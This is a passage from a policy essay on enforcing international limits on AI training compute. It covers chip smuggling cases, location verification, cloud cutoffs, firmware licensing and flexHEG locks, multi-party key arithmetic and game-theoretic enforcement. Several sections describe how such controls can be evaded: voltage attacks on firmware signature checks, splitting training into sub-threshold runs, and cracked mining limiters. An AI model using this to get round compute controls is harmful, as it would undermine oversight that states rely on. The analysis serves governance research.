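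Private firms reacted more strongly than the text required. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks reportedly paused loans for related projects. This is a familiar weakness of gatekeeper liability, because a firm that bears the whole penalty for a bad customer but earns only a modest profit from a good one will turn away good customers along with bad ones.

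### Smuggled chips

Withholding new chips works only if the seller knows who the buyer is. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company in Texas, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said that between October 2024 and May 2025 he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide the destination. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. In a related scheme, according to prosecutors, workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "Sandkyan". The buyers had appeared to the sellers to be ordinary American or third-country customers.

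The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is much larger and less settled. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List only on November 23, 2026. Suppliers need a license to sell controlled American goods to companies on that list.

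Nvidia thus acted seventeen months before the government did, which counts in favor of private enforcement. But it acted only after investigators had asked for its records, and its refusal did not recover any chips it had already sold.

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm sells supply-chain data, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips there draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. At a kilowatt per chip, roughly what an H100 and its cooling use, that would be 1.5 million chips, or fewer if some are newer models that draw more power. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. They explain that China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so Taiwanese servers that travel through a third country appear only in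 China's figures for this trade. The gap includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. They infer that many are AI servers from the average price of those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000 each.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before they are exported. License holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. In mid-November 2026, ABC News still listed tracking AI chips among the proposals before the Senate.

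The leading method for checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its built-in key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometers away. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur and the chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in a decoy near the server. It also can't show whether a chip that never replies is in China, in storage or broken.

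*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this approach with others, such as video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips. It favors a centralized system of these signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The cost would be "feasible but non-trivial". According to the study, location checks would likely generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they also have significant shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention.

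CSET recommends making one entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, because otherwise each seller could blame the next. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. A third party certified by BIS would operate the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The arrangement would create a single list of where a large part of the world's AI chips are supposed to be, under rules set by one government.

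Location checks would have exposed Hsu's shipments if the chips had responded to them from China. They would not help with rented compute, because a chip in a Malaysian data center is still in its permitted location even if a Chinese customer uses it around the clock.

### A cutoff in practice

Cloud providers have ended service to powerful customers before, though not over a training run. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, which had said in May that a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, opened a second review. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had "ceased and disabled" some cloud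 storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defense ministry.

Microsoft acted under its own terms, which forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and no government had ordered the cutoff. Smith said the reviewers had relied on the company's business records and had not looked at the customer's content. A provider can evidently reach a finding from billing data and internal messages without opening the customer's files, which is encouraging for AI verification. But the inquiry began only after a leak to journalists, and Microsoft had looked a few months earlier and missed the problem.

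Fifty days passed between the report and the cutoff. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands within days of the first article, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If the unit had begun a sixty-day training run on the day the article appeared, the run would have had only ten days left when Microsoft acted. A cloud provider may take weeks to decide to stop a job, even though it can then do so in minutes.

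Microsoft investigated, judged and imposed the penalty itself, and announced no outside appeal. The unit could complain to the company or switch to another provider. A smaller customer with no alternative would have been worse off, unless it could go to court. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licenses and that European law did not apply in India. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

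### Whether this spreads power or lends it to one government

Power is less widely spread among intermediaries than the number that can act alone suggests. Any cloud provider may drop a customer without asking a government or a rival firm, but as the Israeli unit's departure shows, a refusal has little effect if someone else will take the business. The refusals that nobody can get around come from the parts of the chip supply chain with few suppliers, where a government often makes the decision.

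Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather information about everyone who uses it (the panopticon effect) or shut some of them out (the chokepoint effect). Their main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. The United States obtained SWIFT data to track terrorist financing, and in 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Customer checks by cloud providers could have a panopticon effect, and chip licenses already have a chokepoint effect.

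American control over the chip hubs also extends to foreign companies. The United States claims authority under its export rules over many foreign-made chips if American technology went into them, and this covers TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but Washington has pressed it for years to restrict sales to China, and ABC News reports that one of the Senate proposals would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on Chinese chipmakers. Smaller members of the hypothetical agreement would have no vote on these controls.

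Very few people made the rule on rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department ordered and wrote it. Johnson notes that BIS adopted it without prior notice and comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The thousands of private firms that now carry it out had no part in deciding what it should require.

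Megaspeed's treatment raises the question of due process more sharply. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing rests on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, without stating that any diversion occurred. License applications for the listed companies will face a presumption of denial. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, made the decision, and any request for removal goes back to the same committee. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed maintains it did "lawful business". Officials have a fair argument for a low standard, since a company under suspicion could resell its chips during a long trial, but the standard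 is lower than the one Tucker proposed for punishing states.

#### Conflicts of interest

Private enforcers have interests of their own. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A provider that reported a developer it had invested in would lose both cloud revenue and money on its investment. It would also have a motive to report that developer's competitors promptly. Google and Amazon have a further conflict of interest because they train frontier models themselves, and customer checks would give them an early view of what rival developers were doing.

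Personal ties can have the same effect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him on the day the government blacklisted Megaspeed. This does not show that the relationship influenced sales, but it would be hard to design a treaty around one supplier's judgment when outsiders cannot tell how the supplier reached it.

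Cryptography could help with part of this. If a provider's machines sent signed totals of each customer's chip-hours to a regulator, the provider could not leave its partner out of the reports unnoticed, and its own researchers would not need to see the details of a competitor's work.

#### Losing the leverage by using it

A customer that expects a cutoff will look for another supplier. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European open-source product. Office software is fairly easy to replace, but nobody outside the existing supply chain can yet make the best AI chips in comparable numbers.

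China is trying to reduce its dependence on American chips. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero, because the United States restricted sales and China discouraged purchases. Some Chinese buyers turned to smuggled or rented chips, as the Megaspeed investigation suggests, and others to domestic suppliers such as Huawei. China also controls supplies that other countries depend on. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that chip factories and many other industries need, but it suspended the controls a month later as part of a truce with Washington.

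Chinese chips are still behind, so the leverage remains, and some officials would argue that a delay of several years is worth having even if it ends in a rival supply chain. But a rival supply chain would also make verification harder, because tracking chips from the factory onward is practical only while few companies make them. It would be built specifically to be out of American reach, with its own factories and records, and inspectors could track its chips only if China let them in.

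## Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Because a supplier loses most of its leverage once it has delivered a chip, several researchers have proposed chips that need continuing permission to work. Under offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a current signed permission. Whoever signs the permissions can therefore stop the chip years after the sale, without physical access to it. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND set out the idea in early 2024, as did Onni Aarne and colleagues in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

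### One license from request to expiry

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) works out the simplest version, which would need only new firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. Each license is a small file that contains a serial number, the identity of one chip, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about a week at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second.

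Suppose the cloud company in the invented case wants another week for its data center:

1. Request: the company collects the identity numbers of its chips and sends them to the regulator, perhaps with a statement of where the chips are and what they will do. An email is enough, so the chips need no internet connection.
2. Check: the regulator decides whether the company may go on using the chips. It can demand signed messages showing that the chips have used up their earlier licenses, which makes it harder to build a stockpile.
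3. Signature: the regulator signs the 20,000 files with its private key. Changing a single digit in a file would make its signature invalid.
4. Installation: each chip checks the signature, confirms that the license names it, and confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number permanently, so that nobody can use the license twice.
5. Expiry: the chip counts down its allowance as it works. At zero it halts until it receives another license.

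A milder version, described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), would slow the chip down at expiry instead of stopping it.

The chip must record serial numbers in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. One option is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each weekly license used up one, 100 fuses would last less than two years. Petrie suggests issuing longer licenses, but these also take longer to run out after a violation. If the agency discovered the undeclared run on day 22 and the regulator stopped issuing weekly licenses, the last chips would halt by day 29, with the model 48 percent trained. With three-month licenses, the developer could finish the run on a license it obtained on the first day.

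The license does not describe what the chip is computing. The chip counts cycles the same way for an AI model and a weather simulation, so the regulator has to learn about a violation from some other source.

### Permission to continue or an order to stop

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider expiring licenses the only reliable form of remote off switch. If a regulator had to send a signed order to stop the chips, the owner could block it, because the owner controls what information reaches them. Blocking a license would only hurt the owner.

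The two designs also differ when the regulator fails to act. If its members cannot agree, chips keep running under the design that requires an order to stop them, but halt under the design that requires a license. Licensing makes the penalty the default, as the snapback of sanctions on Iran did. But if the regulator lost its keys or funding, licensing would also shut down the chips of everyone who had followed the rules.

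### Chips that check the work

Other designs would also have the hardware check the work. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can compare the work with a set of rules and block anything that breaks them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

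The processors in a data center exchange signed messages, so together they can add up all the operations that went into a model, including its earlier versions. If the rule capped training at 10^25 operations, the chips in the invented case would stop on day 15 without needing an agency to notice the run or a council to vote.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still try to get around the limit by training several smaller networks, each below it, and combining them later into one system. The processors would detect only separate, permitted runs. Such a system would probably perform worse than a model trained as a whole, and regulators could look for many similar runs happening at the same time. The processors also cannot detect what someone will do with a result, because a search for weaknesses in software looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit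 them.

Rules enforced by chips usually treat all users alike, whereas an official who issues licenses can single out one company. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a group of states could still target one country by writing a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly there. It therefore matters a great deal who may change the rules.

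### Dividing the keys

One way to limit this power is multi-party approval, a rule that an action needs signatures from a set number of independent keyholders. Suppose that a hostile government or criminal group has a 10 percent chance of capturing any given keyholder, by hacking, bribery or threats, and would use the key to shut down chips without good reason. With one keyholder, the chance of an abusive shutdown is 10 percent. If a shutdown needs three signatures out of five, the attacker has to capture at least three keyholders, and the chance falls to about 0.9 percent:

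10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086

Justified shutdowns also become harder. If each keyholder would sign one with 70 percent probability, at least three of the five would sign 84 percent of the time. Requiring all five signatures would reduce the chance of abuse to one in 100,000, but a justified shutdown would succeed only 17 percent of the time.

Under licensing, keyholders stop a chip by withholding their signatures, so a stricter rule has the opposite effect. The table uses the same probabilities, so each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing to sign and a 70 percent chance of refusing when it should.

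| Signatures a chip needs to run | Refusals that stop it | Chance of an abusive shutdown | Chance that a justified shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 17% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% | 97% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 99.8% |

If every keyholder must sign a license, any one of them can turn off all the chips by refusing. At the other extreme, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests accepting a license from any one of several major states, so that a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. If the developer's home state were one of them, it could keep licensing the developer's chips indefinitely.

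The same work proposes that any change to the rules require a signature from every state in a small group of major powers. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, which would force chip owners to install the next one. If the powers could not agree on a new version, a majority of them could extend the old one. Without that option, a single state could let the world's chips lock up until the others met its demands. But if an extension needed too few signatures, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers.

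These percentages assume that the keyholders act independently, but keyholders from rival states would not. Suppose the developer's home state and an ally hold two of the five keys and will never agree to stop the run. Under the three-refusal rule, the other three keyholders would all have to refuse, and the chance of a justified shutdown would fall from 84 to 34 percent (0.7^3). If the rival power and an ally held two keys and wanted to shut down a competitor without cause, they would need to capture only one of the other three keyholders and would have a 27 percent chance of doing so. If each bloc held two keys, the fifth keyholder would decide every dispute between them and would come under heavy pressure from both.

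### A pause that stops everyone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a system that cannot single anyone out. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggests putting a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. To keep running, the hardware would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Buterin prefers legal liability and would turn to this system only if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

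Once the three bodies had signed for the week, their signatures would work on every chip, because they would not name any device, and anyone could pass them on. The hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so the bodies could not give them privately to favored users. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* quotes Buterin calling the system "all-or-nothing". A government could not use it to shut down one company, and could not easily exempt its own armed forces, an exemption Buterin expects governments to write into ordinary AI laws.

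For the same reason, the system could not punish the developer in the invented case. To stop the developer's 20,000 chips, the three bodies would have to stop about 20 million, almost all of them belonging to others. At $2 per chip-hour, a week's pause would cost about $6.8 billion. The bodies would be very unlikely to do this over one undeclared run, and the developer would know it. Buterin's design suits a danger that comes from AI development in general.

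It also lets each of the three bodies stop everything by refusing to sign. If an attacker had a 10 percent chance of capturing each one, the chance of capturing at least one would be 27 percent. Buterin regards the pause as a stopgap, because work that needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop about five years later.

### Licenses that outsiders can see but not withhold

Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement where the Verifier sees every license but cannot veto any. The Prover would issue its own licenses using a few chips known to the Verifier, which would monitor all communication with them. In the invented case, the home state could keep licensing the developer's 20,000 chips, and the agency could not stop it. But if the state had another 5,000 chips in a hidden data center, it would have to license them through the same monitored chips, and the agency would notice.

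This would help with hidden sites, where other detection methods are weakest, without giving a foreign body direct power over the Prover's data centers. An attacker could still stop those data centers by destroying the few chips that issue licenses, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backups in highly secure places.

Licensing could also ease disputes over missing chips. A government might claim to have lost a shipment of chips that it had actually moved to a secret site. If other states could confirm that nobody was licensing those chips, they would not have to decide whether to believe the claim. Petrie and colleagues note that this is harder than confirming that a license exists, because the license itself is proof of its existence.

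### Who controls the firmware

In Petrie's design, a chip checks the regulator's signature against a public key in its firmware, which the chip's manufacturer signs. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could therefore sign firmware that accepts a different regulator's licenses or requires none. Dividing the licensing key among five holders does little good if the manufacturer can bypass them all by changing the firmware. If an attacker had a 10 percent chance of capturing the manufacturer's key, the chance of an abusive shutdown under the three-of-five rule would rise from 0.9 to 10.8 percent.

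A stolen licensing key would let its holder produce unlimited licenses, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists forged licenses as a major enforcement risk. Chip companies have lost signing credentials before. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and published two of its code-signing certificates, which criminals then used to make malware look like Nvidia software. Those certificates were for Windows programs and would not have let anyone change a chip's firmware.

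The flexHEG design would divide control of the firmware too. The factory would put the keys of several states into each guarantee processor during assembly, and the processor would accept only updates signed by enough of those states. All sides would have to inspect the design and watch the assembly, because a hidden backdoor would defeat the purpose. Existing chips might allow a partial version. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer authority over a chip's software from the manufacturer to a Verifier by revoking the old keys.

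### Mistakes and sabotage

A false alarm that locks an honest developer's chips costs the developer money immediately, whereas an inquiry would give it time to explain. A false alarm that sets off the tamper response may destroy the chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore make rare false positives a design requirement. One way to limit the damage is to have chips revert to a baseline set of rules when their licenses expire. Under those rules, small clusters could run anything, and larger ones could run work that authorities had approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model while its cloud provider settled a dispute with the regulator.

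Compulsory updates also risk spreading one mistake to every chip. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Chips that must install new firmware every three months could fail on a similar scale, though spreading the deadlines over several weeks would give engineers a chance to catch an error.

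An enemy could also disable the regulator's servers so that its rival's data centers halt as their licenses run out. FlexHEG's tamper response works separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but this does not keep a chip running without a license. The most worrying case is a state that secretly defeats the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's.

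*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that an agreement with verification alone would probably be more stable than one with built-in locks, because without locks, a state that caught its rival cheating could resume training at once. In the paper's simple model of two rivals, the agreement can hold if the first to break it has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, the race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives a similar limit. If the existing balance is worth 1 and losing and catastrophe are each worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is nearly the same as keeping it. If locks on the rival's chips raised the cheater's chance of winning to 90 percent, breaking the agreement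 would be worth about 1.2, clearly more than keeping it.

### What the host state can do

The host state has the chips on its territory, and it has laboratories and plenty of time to attack them. One known attack disturbs a chip's voltage just as it checks the signature on its firmware, so that forged firmware passes. Petrie expects physical attacks to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Those obstacles might stop a smuggler, but a superpower could afford the equipment. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

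The record of similar technology supports that doubt. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features for protected computing, and several cases where individual researchers with small budgets broke the protections of leading companies. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors.

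Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a state could use millions of AI systems with the skills of human experts to search for weaknesses in verification equipment. It also argues that AI progress could become so fast that a delay of several days would be too long, in which case a weekly license might expire too late. Daily licenses would stop a violator sooner, but a one-day failure at the regulator would then cause a worldwide shutdown.

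The locks also don't restrict chips that lack them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. This includes one to four years to change the designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become obsolete. Replacing the network card in existing servers with a secure version would be quicker. Replacing all of the roughly 20 million frontier chips at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion.

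New firmware could reach chips already in use, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favorable treatment in future export decisions. Neither incentive would persuade an owner that buys its chips from a domestic supplier outside the agreement. Petrie and colleagues accept that any state able to make its own AI chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing unlocked ones, although the other parties might notice early enough to respond.

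### The dispute over kill switches

Chip buyers and chip makers have both reacted badly to the idea. On July 31, 2025, nearly three months after the Chip Security Act reached the Senate, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The agency mentioned American calls for tracking features and claims that remote shutdown technology was already mature. The bill required location checks but not a shutdown mechanism.

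Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a blog post on August 5 that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that such controls would help hackers. He also rejected the comparison with features that let people find or erase their phones remotely, because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since few Chinese companies would buy a chip that Washington could turn off. Reber's security argument is still serious, and the vulnerabilities that Baker and colleagues list support it. The argument is strongest against a secret control held by one party. An open design with divided keys would remove the secrecy but would still give attackers a target.

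China's reaction suggests that a lock imposed through American export rules would drive buyers toward domestic chips without foreign locks. Rivals might accept locks more readily if both sides adopted them. FlexHEG devices could let a state bind its own chips to rules that even it could not cancel for a fixed period. Petrie and colleagues suggest that two states could take turns locking some of their chips, so that neither had to lock all its chips first.

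Some of the necessary parts already exist. The H100's secure boot feature is meant to block any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential model tests on protected hardware with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers monitor their own chips but cannot change how the chips operate.

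Licensing has moved more slowly than its supporters hoped. Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support it within a year, but Koopmanschap and Barten still described it as a proposal in 2026. They compare eight plans for international agreements, of which three include licensing through firmware and four include kill switches.

The closest thing to a field test began in February 2021, when Nvidia started selling video game graphics cards that roughly halved their own speed if they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from the first model. By May 2022 a mining company, with far fewer resources than a government and much less to gain, was distributing a program that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards.

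## Collective enforcement without a central authority

Villages, merchants and trading states have kept common rules for long periods even though nobody could force the strongest of them to obey. The members of an AI agreement would have to do something similar unless they were willing to rely on one government's suppliers or on locks that a determined owner can break.

Enforcement is decentralized when several actors can each impose a sanction, or sanctions follow from a rule agreed in advance, and no single actor can order or stop the whole response. In the invented case, the rival power could respond to the undeclared run with reciprocity, by also ignoring the training limit. The members' council could instead confirm the violation and allow the rival to raise tariffs on the developer's home state by a fixed amount. All the other members could also refuse to sell chips to the violator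 or share models with it. This is outcasting, which punishes the violator without force by denying it the benefits of cooperation. The developer could also lose a deposit it posted before the run.

| Form | Who decides | Who carries it out | What the violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The injured member | The same member | That member's restraint |
| Authorized retaliation | A common body | The injured member | Benefits up to an approved amount |
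| Outcasting | The members, often under an agreed rule | Most or all members | The benefits of cooperation |
| Forfeited deposit | A rule fixed in advance | Whoever holds the deposit | The deposit |

### When repeated dealings keep a promise

Suppose two states decide every year whether to observe a limit on training runs. If both observe it, each gets R = 6. If both ignore it, each gets P = 2. A state that cheats while the other complies gets T = 10, and its victim gets less than 2. In a single year, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

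Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed how repetition can change this. Each state complies until the other cheats, then ignores the limit forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Complying forever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A cheater gets T once and P in every later year:

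T + δP/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. A government puts less weight on the future if it is impatient or unsure how long it will stay in office. One that discounts the future by 10 percent a year and sees a 20 percent chance of losing power each year has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is above the threshold, so it would comply.

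If cheating goes undetected for four rounds, the cheater collects T four times before anyone responds. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, which raises the threshold for δ to about 0.84. The government in the example would then cheat, because it complies only if violations are detected within about two years. If monitoring devices detected violations within two months, an annual weight of 0.02 would be enough, and almost any government gives the future more weight than that.

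Sharing information about a violation matters as much as getting it quickly. Suppose that each of the fourteen members deals with a different partner every round. If only the victim learns that it was cheated, it cannot refuse to cooperate with the cheater until they meet again thirteen rounds later, and cooperation needs a weight of about 0.95. If all members learn of the violation at once and refuse to cooperate with the cheater, the threshold falls back to 0.5. A proof that any member can check would help spread this information, at least for declared runs.

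The calculation assumes that there is always another round in which the others can hurt the cheater. Suppose instead that one round of cheating has a chance w of producing a permanent lead, after which the cheater gets 10 every year regardless of what anyone does. The condition becomes

δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − w)

A one-in-four chance of such a lead raises the threshold to 0.67. If the chance is one half or more, no weight below 1 is enough. Patience can then make a violation more attractive, because a patient state values a lasting lead more. Repeated dealings could therefore support limits on training only while a single violation is unlikely to decide the competition, or while others can stop a training run before it produces the model.

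Endless punishment is also dangerous when checks can fail by accident, since one false alarm would end the agreement. The threat is not very believable either, because after a few years both sides would gain by restarting the agreement. In the computer tournaments described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984), a strategy called tit for tat did best. It copied the other player's last move, so it punished and forgave at once. In the example, a two-round punishment deters cheating if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires a weight of at least about 0.62. This is somewhat higher than the weight endless punishment requires, but the agreement can recover much more easily.

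### Each member would rather that another one punished

A second problem appears when there are more than two members. Suppose a member loses 3 by joining a chip embargo against the violator. Its participation also discourages later violations, which gives a benefit of 1 to each of the thirteen members that kept the rules, including itself. The group gains 13 in return for a loss of 3, but the member that bears the loss gains only 1. Each member therefore hopes the others will impose the embargo.

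A chip seller that stays out may also pick up the customers members turn away, so staying out becomes more profitable as the group grows. The group could punish members that fail to punish, but this also burdens those who do it, so each member again has a reason to leave it to others.

People sometimes punish free riders even when doing so costs them money and brings no material benefit. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), groups of four students decided how much to contribute to a common project. Each student could then pay one unit of money to take three from another member. The groups changed after every round, so punishers could not benefit if the people they punished contributed more later. 84 percent of the students punished at least once, mostly targeting members who had contributed little, and contributions rose. Anger seems to have motivated many of them.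 But the sums were small, and a government that would lose a major export market by punishing a violator has a much stronger reason to leave the punishment to others.

### Merchant courts and village pastures

One solution is to give each member a private reason to take part. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, built a model around the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants often traded with people they might not meet again. A private judge kept a record of unpaid judgments. Before a deal, a merchant could pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the other merchant had any unpaid judgments. Only merchants who had paid this fee could appeal to the judge if they were cheated. If the cheater then ignored an order to pay damages, the judge recorded it, and later merchants refused to trade with the cheater.

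The judge had no power to seize anything. The fee solved the free-rider problem because a merchant who skipped the inquiry also lost the right to appeal, which made him an easy target for cheating. The system works only if inquiries and appeals are cheap compared with the value of a trade and the judge does not take bribes.

The history behind the model is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, argue that public officials, above all those of the counts of Champagne, enforced contracts at the fairs. The model shows that a court without coercive power can work under certain conditions, but the fairs are poor evidence that their court worked without it.

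*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) uses real cases to study how communities manage shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let farmers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official could fine violators and keep half of the money, so the fines paid for enforcement. In communities whose arrangements lasted, the monitors usually answered to the users, users had a cheap local forum for settling disputes, and penalties began small and grew with repeated or serious violations.

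Small first penalties suit a system with false alarms. They also reassure other members that someone is watching, without driving out a person who made one mistake. But farmers in Törbel could easily see one another's cows, expected their children to live in the village, and could not take over the valley by cheating for one summer. Ostrom also found that communities did better when outside governments did not challenge their right to make their own rules. An AI agreement has no government above it, and its two largest members could ignore the other twelve.

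Chip sales could still use the merchant court's method. Members could keep a public register of failed checks that a developer had not explained or corrected, and suppliers would consult it before each sale. A supplier that didn't consult the register would lose its protection from liability if the chips were later used in an undeclared run. The register would need someone honest to decide when to remove an entry, but it would not need any power over the developer.

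### Shutting violators out of trade

In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue that treaties often work by denying violators the benefits of membership, and that the other members usually do this themselves. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is one of their examples. They reject the common complaint that international law is not really law because it has no police.

If a WTO member loses a trade case and does not correct the violation, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually through tariffs. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to a level equivalent to the continuing harm. Permission is automatic unless every member, including the winner, opposes it, so the loser cannot block it.

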